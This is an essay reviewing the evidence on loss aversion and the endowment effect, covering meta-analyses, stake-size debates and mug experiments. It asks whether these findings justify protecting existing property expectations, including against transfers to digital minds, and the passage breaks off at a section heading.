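# Loss aversion and the endowment effect as evidence for protecting expectations

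## What is the argument from loss aversion to stable property?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect is the closely related finding that people value a thing more once they own it. Psychologists and economists have studied both since about 1980, often in experiments with small sums of money or everyday goods such as coffee mugs. Lawyers took an interest because much of property law concerns when one person, or the state, may take what another has.

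If losing a thing does more harm than receiving it does good, then moving it from one person to another leaves the two of them worse off on balance, even when they are alike in every other way. Zamir (2012), in *Loss Aversion and the Law*, concludes that, other things equal, the law should prefer withholding a benefit to taking one away, and that lawmakers should be cautious about reforms that create both gainers and losers. This reasoning is a reason to leave property with its present owners, and it does not assume that they deserve it.

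The question becomes pressing when the possible recipients could benefit far more than the people who lose. A digital mind is a computer-based mind with interests that matter morally for its own sake, and it is uncertain whether any exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such minds could get much more well-being from a given resource than people can. Digital minds might need fewer resources to stay alive, run thousands of times faster than a brain, and never get bored of their pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a super-beneficiary. In one of their hypothetical cases, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If we simply added up welfare, the energy would go to the digital minds.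 But humans already own or expect to own most of what such minds would use, so it matters how much, if at all, their aversion to losing it changes the total.

### Reference points and the value function

For a long time economists modelled choice without distinguishing a loss from a missed gain. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that people weigh the usefulness of money rather than its amount, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed that idea into modern expected utility theory in 1944. On the standard reading of their theory, people care only about the wealth they end up with. Someone who finishes the year with $50,000 is equally well off whether they began it with $40,000 or $60,000.

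Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed instead that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Of the two people who finish with $50,000, one has gained $10,000 and the other has lost $10,000, so they are likely to feel very differently about the year. The reference point is often what a person has now, but it can also be what they expected to have, or what the people around them have. In Zamir's example, an employee whose pay rises by less than everyone else's may experience the rise as a loss.

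The value function is the curve that links the size of a gain or loss to its weight in a person's choices. Its simplest version has two straight pieces:

v(x) = x, when x is a gain

v(x) = −λ|x|, when x is a loss

Here x is the change from the reference point, and |x| is its size without the minus sign. The loss aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Suppose someone finds a $20 note in the morning and drops another down a drain in the afternoon, and counts each event as a change from what they had just before it. If λ is 1, the person is loss-neutral and the two events cancel out. If λ is 2, the find counts for 20 and the loss for minus 40, so they would have had to find $40 to offset the loss. If λ is below 1, the person is loss-tolerant and the find outweighs the loss. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect,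 Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, put the ratio at about 2 to 1 for small and moderate sums, so 2 is a convenient figure for examples, though few of the losses that concern property lawyers are small.

In the full theory, the curve bends. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, explain its shape by loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further dollar matters less the further one already is from the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observe that the step from losing $100 to losing $200 seems larger than a step of the same size further out. If this curve were applied directly to public policy, one person's loss of $200 would count for less than two people's losses of $100 each, so it would be better to concentrate a loss than to spread it. Most people who think about taxation or insurance believe the opposite. The straight-line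 version avoids this problem and is enough for the argument about property, which depends on the slope being steeper for losses than for gains.

### The endowment effect and its two prices

Owning a house or a field is not much like gambling over money. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended loss aversion to choices that involve no risk, where a person decides only whether to keep a thing or exchange it. Richard Thaler had already named the endowment effect in 1980. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate it with an economist they knew who bought some Bordeaux at about $10 a bottle. The wine later rose to $200 at auction. The economist occasionally drinks a bottle, but would neither sell nor buy one at the auction price.

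Researchers measure the endowment effect by comparing two prices. Willingness to accept is the least an owner would take to give a thing up, and willingness to pay is the most a non-owner would spend to get it. In a 1974 study that Zamir cites, waterfowl hunters would pay an average of $247 to keep hunting, but asked an average of $1,044 to sell their right to hunt.

Loss aversion offers a simple explanation of such gaps. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone as a gain, and λ is 2. Giving it up then counts as a loss of 6, so an owner will want $6 for it. A non-owner will pay $3 if they do not feel the spending as a loss. If they do, they will offer only $1.50, because each dollar spent also counts double, and the ratio between the two prices will be λ squared. Kahneman and colleagues think that buyers do not feel ordinary spending as a loss unless the price seems unusually high. When buyers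 do not feel the spending as a loss, the ratio is close to λ.

The gap matters to law because a court that orders compensation has to choose a price. If the state seized the economist's wine and paid the market price of $200 a bottle, the economist would still count it as a loss. Legal Planet's *The Talmud and the Endowment Effect* finds the same choice in a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud on damages for pain. The older rule there sets damages at what a person would have to receive before agreeing to suffer a burn. One rabbi proposes using what the person would pay to escape it, and another objects that this is a different question. The post's translation is tentative, but if it is right, the distinction was in legal use some fifteen centuries before anyone ran an experiment on it.

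### Bentham and Holmes

The connection between property and the pain of losing it is also old in philosophy. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote that "property is nothing but a basis of expectation", a line that *Property's Morale* (Davidson 2011) uses as an epigraph. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham argued that expectations tie people's present to their future and allow them to plan. When an event defeats an expectation that the law has encouraged, he wrote, it causes a separate harm, the "pain of disappointed expectation".

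Bentham distinguished the pain of losing property from merely lacking it. Someone who never had a fortune goes without the happiness it would have brought, which he called a negative evil. Losing a fortune adds the pain of loss, because the owner had made plans around it, promised it to heirs, or spent years working on it. Bentham added that attacks on property spread fear to other owners and discourage industry.

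Much of later property theory has dealt with that fear and discouragement. In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman wrote of "demoralization costs", which, as Davidson describes them, include the production that society forgoes when losers and onlookers are discouraged. These costs would exist even if λ were 1, because a farmer who expects someone to seize the crop has reason not to sow, whether or not losing a crop hurts more than gaining one pleases. The argument from loss aversion concerns the extra harm to the person who loses, and it would still apply if nobody else heard about the seizure and it didn't change anyone's willingness to work.

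Bentham held that the legislator's first duty is to maintain the existing distribution of property, and that equality should give way when it conflicts with security. He applied this both to America, where in his account the cultivator owned the land, and to Russia, where the cultivator was a slave, though he admitted that the two arrangements did not produce the same happiness. A principle that protects expectations as such will protect the expectations of slaveholders, and loss aversion alone does not remove that difficulty.

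The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in 1897, when explaining why long use of another person's land can become a legal right. He wrote that a thing long enjoyed as one's own "takes root in your being", and that its owner will resent and resist its removal "however you came by it". Legal Planet treats the remark as an intuitive statement of the endowment effect. Neither Holmes nor Bentham could measure how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. The experiments appear to provide a figure, which would let us ask whether the gain from a particular transfer outweighs the loss.

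### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. When people choose, they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.
2. Losses also feel worse than equal gains feel good, or are worse in some other way, once they have happened.
3. People count the loss from their present holdings, or from what the law has led them to expect.
4. This extra weight belongs in a calculation of welfare.
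5. So a transfer that looks even, one unit taken from one person and given to another who would value it just as much, does net harm.

Experiments test the claim about choice most directly. Someone who turns down a coin toss that would win $110 or lose $100 behaves as step 1 describes, unless another motive explains the refusal. But the refusal shows only how bad the loss seemed beforehand. A family may dread losing its house, yet be content in another one two years later. If people regularly expect losses to feel worse than they do, a λ estimated from choices will overstate the harm that transfers cause. Step 2 is meant to close this gap between choice and harm. The words "or are worse in some other way" allow for the view that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences. On that view, a loss can be worse because the person so strongly wanted to avoid it, whatever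 they feel afterwards.

Step 3 introduces property. Loss aversion concerns departures from a reference point, which need not match legal title. Kahneman and colleagues note that a seller in an ordinary commercial transaction suffers no loss in parting with the goods, and they expect the endowment effect mainly among owners who bought a thing to use rather than to resell. On this account, losing a family home carries extra weight, while losing a warehouse of unsold shoes carries little or none, though both are property. Conversely, a promised inheritance is not yet the heir's property, but failing to receive it may hurt as much as a theft.

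Step 4 moves the argument from psychology to ethics. Fear of flying is real and unpleasant, but few people would redesign a transport system around it without first asking whether it is reasonable. One might think the same about an owner's reluctance to give up property. Zamir holds that every main theory of human welfare should give loss aversion some weight. That is a philosophical claim, so a better estimate of λ could not prove or disprove it.

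The conclusion also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the unit would be worth the same to both people if each received it as a gain. Calling the transfer "even" assumes this, but we can't infer it from λ, which compares a person's losses only with that same person's gains. The second is that the recipient was not counting on the unit. A pensioner whose promised payment fails to arrive has a loss too, and if λ applies to both parties, it cancels out, leaving the ordinary comparison of who needs the money more.

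### When a transfer still raises the total

The argument yields a rule that one can apply to cases. Let g be what a unit would be worth to the loser as a gain, and let b be the benefit to the recipient. Losing the unit costs the loser λ × g, so the transfer changes total welfare by

b − λg

The total rises only if b is greater than λg, meaning that the recipient benefits more than λ times as much as the loser would have benefited from gaining the same unit. The break-even ratio, the value of b/g at which the gain and the loss balance, is λ in this simple case. If λ is 1, this becomes the familiar utilitarian rule of giving each unit to whoever would gain most from it. The utilitarian rule also applies to a unit that nobody yet holds or expects, because giving it to one person takes nothing from another.

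Suppose a unit is worth the same to two people, and losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2). If the unit is transferred from one to the other, the owner loses 2 and the recipient gains 1, so the total falls by 1. If a court reverses the transfer a year later, when the recipient has come to regard the unit as their own, the recipient loses 2 and the original owner gains 1, so the total falls by 1 again. Both people now hold what they held at the start, but the total is down by 2. Unlike an ordinary utilitarian total, which depends only on who has what, a total that includes loss aversion also depends on how they came to have it. This is why the argument supports stability in general but gives little support to any particular distribution.

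The result changes when one person is much richer than the other. Economists often represent the diminishing value of money with logarithmic utility, in which welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth. One more unit of wealth then adds roughly 1 divided by what a person already has. For someone with 100 units, gaining one adds about 0.01 to welfare, so losing one subtracts about 0.02 if losses count double. Someone with 25 units gains about 0.04 from receiving that unit, so the transfer still raises total welfare by about 0.02.

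| Loser has | Recipient has | Cost to loser (λ = 2) | Benefit to recipient | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 |

With logarithmic utility, taking a unit raises the total whenever the loser is more than λ times as rich as the recipient, so redistribution should continue until that ratio falls to λ. If losses counted no more than gains, the total would rise until a transfer of 37.5 units left both people with 62.5. With λ at 2, it stops rising after a transfer of just under 17 units, when one person has about 83 and the other about 42. Loss aversion cuts the justified transfer by more than half in this example but still leaves a substantial one. It would limit transfers even less if the recipient were a super-beneficiary that gained many times more from each unit than its owner did.

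Loss aversion is easy to confuse with the diminishing value of money, because each implies that losing a sum hurts more than gaining it helps. With diminishing value alone, this asymmetry is negligible for small stakes. A person with 100 units, logarithmic utility and no loss aversion would find losing 1 unit about 1 per cent worse than gaining 1 is good, and losing 10 units about 11 per cent worse than gaining 10 is good. Loss aversion is a kink at the reference point, so the ratio of the loss's harm to the gain's benefit stays at λ however small the stake. The diminishing value of money also favours moving resources from rich to poor, because it depends on how much a person has, whereas loss aversion favours leaving holdings as they are, because it depends on whether they rise or fall.

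Holmes compared a man to a tree in the cleft of a rock, whose grown roots nobody can displace without cutting at its life. Judge Richard Posner took the image to be about the diminishing marginal utility of income. In *The Uneasy Case for Adverse Possession*, Stake (2001) rejects that reading and interprets the image through loss aversion. Adverse possession is the rule under which someone who openly occupies land for long enough becomes its owner. For a small strip of garden, only loss aversion would make the occupier's loss much heavier than the former owner's gain. The choice between these explanations matters less for a farm that makes up half of a person's wealth, because under logarithmic utility alone, losing half of one's wealth is about 1.7 times as bad as gaining the same sum would be good. That is not far from the factor of 2 that loss aversion would add.

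## Do people weigh losses more than gains when they gamble?

Most estimates of λ come from mixed gambles, in which a person can win or lose. Suppose a researcher offers someone a coin toss that loses $100 on tails and wins a prize on heads, and raises the prize until the person accepts. If that takes $200, a gain of $200 just balances a loss of $100, and λ is about 2. Researchers can't estimate λ from gambles that offer only losses, because it multiplies every outcome by the same number and so doesn't change which gamble the person prefers.

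This calculation assumes that the value function is straight on each side of the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve bends because it raises each amount to the power 0.88, so a $200 gain counts for less than twice as much as a $100 gain. On that curve, the same person has a λ of 1.84. The calculation also assumes that the person gives heads and tails equal weight. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, give the example of someone who weighs an even chance of winning at 0.5 but an even chance of losing at only 0.4. If this person is indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with equal stakes, they appear loss-neutral, but their λ is 1.25.

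The best-known estimate of λ is 2.25, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. On their curve, someone with that λ would want a prize of about $250 before risking $100. The figure is the median for 25 graduate students at elite universities on the US West Coast, who chose among lotteries in three sessions with no real money at stake. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, note that Tversky and Kahneman reported no mean and no measure of how much λ varied among the students. Economists who model stock prices were still using 2.25 almost thirty years later.

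### Two averages of the literature

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ reported in 150 articles between 1992 and 2017, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. On these figures, 2.25 is somewhat too high, but it is fair to say that losses count about double.

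Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found a much lower average of 1.31, from 19 estimates in 17 articles. In the argument about property, this lower average would justify more redistribution. With logarithmic utility, redistribution between two people would be justified until the richer had nearly twice as much as the poorer under the first average, and about 1.3 times as much under the second.

Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated a coefficient of loss aversion, whether the data came from a laboratory, a stock market or a television game show, and they mostly used each paper's estimate as reported. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could obtain the raw data, and they fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them. Using one model made the estimates easier to compare, but the selection criteria left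 a small sample that may not represent other studies. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) report in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that only six of the 19 datasets in that sample showed statistically significant loss aversion.

Publication bias could inflate both averages, because journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no loss aversion. Brown and colleagues checked for this by comparing the published papers in their collection with the 20 unpublished ones. The unpublished estimates were about 0.27 lower, at roughly 1.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it can't explain why Walasek and colleagues got an average as low as 1.31, since they used only published work. The choice of studies and the re-estimation are more likely causes.

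A few people with very high values of λ also pull up the average. In 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants, Brown and colleagues found that the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Zeif and Yechiam illustrate the problem with two people, one who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and one who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses (λ = 0.5). Their biases are equal and opposite, yet their average λ is 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion. If we instead divided the weight of gains by the weight of losses, the average would again be 1.25, but would now suggest that gains weigh more. We therefore can't conclude from a mean λ well above 1 that most people are that loss averse.

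Researchers also can't say much about why λ differs so much between studies. The features that Brown and colleagues recorded, such as the type of participant, the kind of reward and the form of the question, explained only about 14 per cent of the variation. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis of the other parts of prospect theory in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, using 812 estimates from 166 papers. The best predictor of an estimate was the method experimenters used to obtain it. For instance, people's value curves looked straighter when they filled in a list of choices than when they faced one choice at a time. Imai and colleagues left λ out because Brown and colleagues had covered it. But researchers often estimate λ together with the bend of the curve, and as the coin toss showed, the same choice can give a λ of 2 or 1.84 depending on that bend. If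 the method changes the estimated bend, it can change λ too.

### A survey of the American public

About half the studies that Brown and colleagues gathered recruited participants at universities. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with representative samples totaling 3,000 American adults, whose payments depended on their choices. Around half were loss-tolerant, meaning they weighed gains more heavily than equal losses.

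One question from the main survey shows the result without any modelling. Respondents could accept or decline a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The toss loses a dollar on average, so a person who weighs losses even slightly more than gains should decline it. Sixty per cent of the public accepted, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Chapman and colleagues had also asked 87 economists and other researchers to predict the results. The researchers' average guess was close for the students, at 31 per cent, but far too low for the public, at 30 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the researchers would have taken the gamble themselves.

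To estimate λ for each person, Chapman and colleagues used a program that chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. It starts with a range of possible values for λ, from 0.1 to 4.5, and for how much the person's value curve bends. After each choice, it raises the probability of the values that fit the choice, lowers the probability of the others, and asks the question that should narrow the range most. For example, someone who accepts a bet that loses money on average will soon be offered a worse one. The program started by assuming an average λ of 2.3, so any bias from that assumption should have made people look more loss averse than they were.

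After 20 questions, the program classed 57 per cent of the main sample as loss-tolerant. A shorter version with 10 questions gave between 47 and 55 per cent. Among students the figures ranged from 16 to 32 per cent, and the average across eleven earlier studies, mostly of students, was 33 per cent. A third of the public had a λ above 1.23 and another third had a λ below 0.57, so the latter group gave a gain nearly twice the weight of an equal loss. When the researchers repeated the short version with one sample about six months later, 71 per cent of those first classed as loss-tolerant were classed that way again.

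Only 39 per cent of the public chose a coin toss for $15 or nothing over $5.90 for certain, though the toss was worth $7.50 on average, so these people did not simply like gambling. They were less willing than the students to gamble when they could only win, and more willing when they could lose.

Cognitive ability predicted loss aversion (λ) better than anything else in the survey. The researchers measured it with six IQ-style questions and three arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored higher were more loss averse, although the correlation was a modest 0.20. The bottom third by score accepted 60 per cent of the mixed gambles that lost money on average, while the top third accepted 35 per cent. But the top third also rejected more of the gambles that favoured them, so neither group made the choices that would have earned it the most on average. College graduates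 under 35 resembled the Pittsburgh students, with 31 per cent loss-tolerant, so the usual laboratory participants may be more loss averse than the general population.

Other large samples gave the opposite result. In the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, studies of the general population gave higher values of λ than studies of students. Chapman and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions partly explains the difference. An earlier study of the general population found a median λ of 2.38, but none of its 56 gambles lost money on average. The study could not distinguish loss-tolerant people from loss-neutral people, because both would accept favourable bets.

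Participants in the American surveys were gambling with the researchers' money, and people may be careless with a sum they have just received for nothing. Before each set of questions that included losses, they received points worth real money. Any loss would come out of these points, so nobody could finish the survey poorer than they began it. Chapman and colleagues answer that a model in which participants took this protection into account fitted their choices very poorly. The students had the same protection and were much more reluctant to risk their points. However, the students knew that theirs would arrive as a gift card within two weeks, while many members of the public had to save up points until they could exchange them.

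### Does loss aversion disappear when the stakes are small?

On the straight-line value function, λ is the same whether someone stands to lose $6 or $6,000. Small bets test this well, because the diminishing value of money can't explain why anyone refuses them. In a 2019 review, *Acceptable losses*, the psychologist Eldad Yechiam argued that the early evidence never supported loss aversion at every size. In the first studies of how people value gains and losses, very large losses weighed more than equal gains, but smaller ones often did not. He also argued that later writers cited some of these studies as evidence of loss aversion when the studies had found none.

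Ert and Erev (2013) raised the same doubt with new experiments in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*. They found that 78 per cent of participants chose a sure zero over an even chance of winning or losing 100 Israeli shekels, then about $30. With 10 shekels at stake, only 52 per cent did. They listed six features of an experiment that make loss aversion more likely to appear, including large numbers and presenting the safe option as the status quo.

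In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues defended the original view with data from 17,720 people in five samples. Four samples were surveys of American households, which asked whether people would take an investment with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100 (one survey used smaller sums). The researchers divided the prize by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who would risk $25 but not $50 got a λ of 2. The median λ was 2 in all four surveys, and also among more than 3,000 millionaires, for whom such sums are trivial. Only 21 per cent of the millionaires who saw the smaller sums would risk $15 to win $20.

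The fifth sample was 360 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland who had recently bought a car. Their gambles offered a prize of €6, and their mean λ was only 1.12. Mrkva and colleagues suggest that the smaller stakes and the car buyers' younger age may partly explain the difference. They also found that more educated people were less loss averse, whereas Chapman and colleagues found the opposite.

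Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the lists inflated estimates of loss aversion. People who switched from accepting to refusing at random points on the list from $10 to $100 would have an average λ of 3.47, because most of the possible switching points imply loss aversion. In the four American surveys, three of which used that list, the average λ was between 3.3 and 3.7. The respondents were certainly not answering at random, since only about 4 per cent would risk $100 to win $100, but any careless answers would have pushed the average up.

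The range of a list can also affect people who answer carefully. Someone who isn't sure what a $50 loss means to them may judge it by the other losses on offer. It is the second largest loss on a list that runs from $10 to $100, but the second smallest on one that runs from $25 to $175, where it may seem mild. When losses rise steadily down the page, people may also treat the questions as a multiple-choice test and look for the most sensible place to stop.

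Zeif and Yechiam first gave the original lists to 400 people online and got much the same results as Mrkva and colleagues. Only 23 per cent took an even bet for $6. They then ran five more studies, with 2,001 people, in which they put the gambles in random order and balanced the lists so that the possible losses extended equally far above and below the prize. The share who took the $6 bet rose to 51 per cent, and in the same two studies the share who took an even bet for $100 rose from 7 to 27 per cent. The table gives results from the studies with balanced lists.

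| Equal gain and loss | Money | Share who took the bet | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | hypothetical | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6 | real | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10 | hypothetical | 63.8% | below 1 |
| $20 | hypothetical | 49.8% | about 1 |
| $40 | hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100 | hypothetical | 33.5% | 1.64 |

Willingness to bet falls by almost half between $10 and $40, which supports the claim that stake size matters. The increase in λ between $40 and $100 is less convincing, because the share who took the bet hardly changed. Refusing every gamble gave a λ of 2 on the $40 list, where the smallest loss was $20, but a λ of 4 on the $100 list, where the smallest loss was $25.

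A balanced list is also biased, because it pulls careless answers towards 1 or below. The calculation that gave 3.47 for Mrkva's list gives an average of about 0.88 for random answers to the balanced $6 list, close to the 0.92 in the table. The cleanest evidence comes from people who saw the even $6 bet before any other gamble, so they had no list to compare it with. Even in the study that used the original amounts, 53 per cent of these people took the bet.

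Bleichrodt and L'Haridon replied that a choice about an even bet mixes loss aversion with the curvature of the value function and the weight people give to probabilities. They separated these in an experiment with students in Rotterdam, which began with a prize of €10 for some and €2,000 for others. First they found the loss that would make a coin toss between the prize and that loss as good as getting nothing. Next they found the sure gain that a student considered as good as an even chance of the prize, and the sure loss that seemed as bad as an even chance of the first loss. These two sure amounts must balance each other, and comparing them involves no probabilities. If the sure gain is €4 and the sure loss is €3, λ is 4 divided by 3, or 1.33.

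The median λ was between 1.24 and 1.46, depending on the stakes, the definition used and whether the students knew the odds. It was slightly lower for small stakes, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared individuals. They conclude that 2.25 is probably too high and that a value of 1.5 or a little less is more plausible.

The choice of formula doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. In Rotterdam, 76 per cent of students preferred nothing to an even bet for €10, while only 36 per cent of Zeif and Yechiam's online participants turned one down for $10. These are simple counts of what people chose, so correcting for the bend of the curve won't close the gap. The difference in participants may explain it. At similar stakes, Chapman and colleagues found that students were far more reluctant than the public to take a bet they could lose.

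If loss aversion is weak below $20 and appears at about $40, the straight-line value function is wrong for small sums, but this barely weakens the argument about property because few legal disputes concern sums as small as $6. The ordinary diminishing value of money can't explain a λ of 1.5 at $100, because it has little effect when the sum is a small part of someone's wealth. But some people may think instead of the cash they have left until payday, and then a loss of $100 could be serious for reasons unrelated to loss aversion.

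### Are these choices preferences or mistakes?

A person who refuses a favourable coin toss may dislike losses, or may have misjudged what the toss is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes with money in them. In the ordinary version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what it held. In the "mirror" version, it opened all the boxes and paid the average, so the payment was certain and anyone could work it out in advance.

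Suppose 50 boxes hold $16 each and the other 50 hold minus $10 each. As a lottery, this is an even chance of winning $16 or losing $10, and a loss-averse person might well prefer to get nothing. The mirror pays the average of the boxes, $3, for certain. No degree of loss aversion can justify choosing nothing over the mirror, because the mirror carries no risk of a loss.

Many participants refused such mirrors anyway. Their choices about lotteries implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, and the apparent loss aversion in mirrors was about 80 per cent as strong. Across all the tasks in the experiment, people who strayed furthest from the average value in lotteries tended to do the same in mirrors. Oprea infers that much of the apparent loss aversion is a mistake people make when something is hard to value. He argues that economists should leave such patterns out of welfare analysis and policy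 design. A further test used university students, trained them more thoroughly and paid five times as much. In that test, apparent loss aversion in mirrors fell from 80 to 54 per cent of its strength in lotteries, which implies that nearly half of it depended on real risk.

Banki and colleagues reanalysed his data in a 2025 comment, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that 75 per cent of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and they attribute the similar treatment of lotteries and mirrors to this group. These participants also chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will treat it as one, so their refusal is not evidence about complexity.

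Oprea replied that the comment greatly overestimates the confusion. He says that the people who passed the test still erred mostly in the directions that prospect theory describes, and that the critics missed this because they relied on medians. In *Reply to Data Colada*, a shorter response to a blog that had taken up the criticism, he denies that his paper rejects prospect theory. He writes that the theory is descriptive and that researchers have long been unsure what it describes. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, also thinks the mirrors support loss aversion as a description of behaviour, which complexity helps to explain. But he considers the behaviour irrational. On this point he is closer to Oprea than his criticism might suggest, because an irrational aversion to losses is weak evidence that losses do extra harm.

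The American surveys only partly fit the complexity account. If people appear loss averse because gambles are hard to value, those who find valuing them easiest should be the least loss averse. Mrkva and colleagues did find less loss aversion among more educated people, but Chapman and colleagues found more of it among people who scored well on reasoning tests. Complexity might lead some people to take bets they should refuse and others to refuse bets they should take. In that case, neither group's λ would reliably measure how much a loss matters to them.

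Oprea's complexity account, if correct, removes part of the evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains when they choose, but it doesn't show whether losses feel worse once they have happened. His participants had to combine the contents of 100 boxes into a single value. An owner whose house stands in the path of a new road may suffer a great deal without having to do any such calculation.

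### From coin tosses to losing property

The losses that matter most in property law are far larger than any researchers have imposed. Where participants could lose real money, they usually risked a few dollars out of a stake they had just received. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used hypothetical gambles even for stakes of €10, explaining that few people will join an experiment in which they might lose a substantial amount of their own money. The imaginary prizes in their high-stakes version ran to several thousand euros, still far less than the price of a house. For a loss that changes how someone lives, λ has to be extrapolated from these small or imaginary sums. The diminishing value of money also matters at that size, and adding a λ of 2 to it risks counting the same harm twice.

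Gambles are also voluntary. People may decline a bet because they prefer to keep things as they are, as much as because they dislike losing. In one of their studies, Zeif and Yechiam changed only the wording, from accepting or rejecting a bet to choosing between the bet and nothing, and the average λ for small stakes fell from 1.00 to 0.84. An owner facing compulsory purchase cannot refuse. The λ from gambles may therefore overstate the harm of a taking because it includes a reluctance to act, or understate it because it leaves out resentment at being compelled.

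It also matters whose λ we use, because a wealth tax or land seizure falls on people who have something to take. Chapman and colleagues found that loss-averse people owned more financial assets than loss-tolerant people, even after controlling for income, education and home ownership, though the link was weak. The loss-tolerant half of the public therefore holds somewhat less than half of what a government could take, and the people affected by a policy that falls mainly on the wealthy would be more loss-averse than the public as a whole. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have had a recent financial shock, such as losing a job. The survey can't show whether these shocks made them more tolerant of losses or their willingness to risk money led to the shocks.

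Finally, these estimates are for money. Brown and colleagues left out studies that compare willingness to accept with willingness to pay, unless the original researchers had calculated a λ, so the average of 1.955 is weak evidence of how people value the particular things they own. In the American surveys, most people asked more to give up something they owned than they would pay to get it. But the people with the largest gaps between the two prices were no more loss averse in their gambles than anyone else.

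## Do people value things more because they own them?

Most of the evidence on how people value the things they own comes from experiments on the endowment effect. These experiments bear on two separate claims. The first is that people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, and the second is that they do so because losing the thing would weigh more than gaining it. Legal scholars, including Stake, have cited the experiments as evidence of loss aversion, as though the two claims were the same. But owners can have other reasons for naming a high price. Someone who refuses $5 for a mug because the shop charges $6 may not mind parting with it at all, and $6 would fully compensate them if the state took it. The property argument depends on the claim about losses, or something close to it.

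### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

The simplest test is to give people one thing and offer to swap it for another. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate, which they could take instead by holding up a coloured paper. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and 55 started with neither and chose between them. Of those who started with neither, 56 per cent chose the mug. But 89 per cent of those who started with a mug kept it, and only 10 per cent of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug.

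If ownership made no difference, about 44 per cent of the mug owners should have swapped, but only 11 per cent did. The students' budgets can't explain this, because nobody needed money to trade. Trading also took almost no effort, because helpers made each swap on the spot. Loss aversion would explain the result, because a mug owner with a λ of 2 will swap only if gaining the chocolate is worth more than twice as much to them as gaining a mug.

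Swaps show that ownership matters, but they don't measure how much. Knetsch therefore gave two smaller chocolate bars to each of 41 students and two dollars to each of another 39, and asked them for the least they would accept in exchange. Students who had the chocolate valued it at about $1.83 on average, while those who had the money valued the chocolate at $0.90.

Some economists thought that such differences came from habits of bargaining and would disappear in a market where people could learn. Kahneman and colleagues tested this in markets they ran in 1990. Students at Cornell University first traded tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash a token was worth to that student, and gave tokens to half the class. The price was exactly what supply and demand predicted, and the number of trades was never off by more than one. The students evidently understood the rules and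 found it easy to trade, so confusion or inconvenience probably doesn't explain what they did next.

The experimenters then gave out 22 mugs at random, which sold for $6 in the university shop. About half the mugs should have passed to students who liked them more, for a total of 11 trades. In four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would sell for no less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than about $2.50.

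Sellers in this market had an advantage over buyers because they began with a free mug. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues removed that difference by adding "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers faced the same decision, since they too would leave with one or the other. Yet the median seller wanted $7.12, while the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Choosers valued the mug about as little as buyers did, even though they did not have to spend anything, so the gap came mainly from the owners' reluctance to give up their mugs. If loss aversion was the cause, dividing the sellers' price by the choosers' gives a λ of about 2.3.

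### Do the instructions create the gap?

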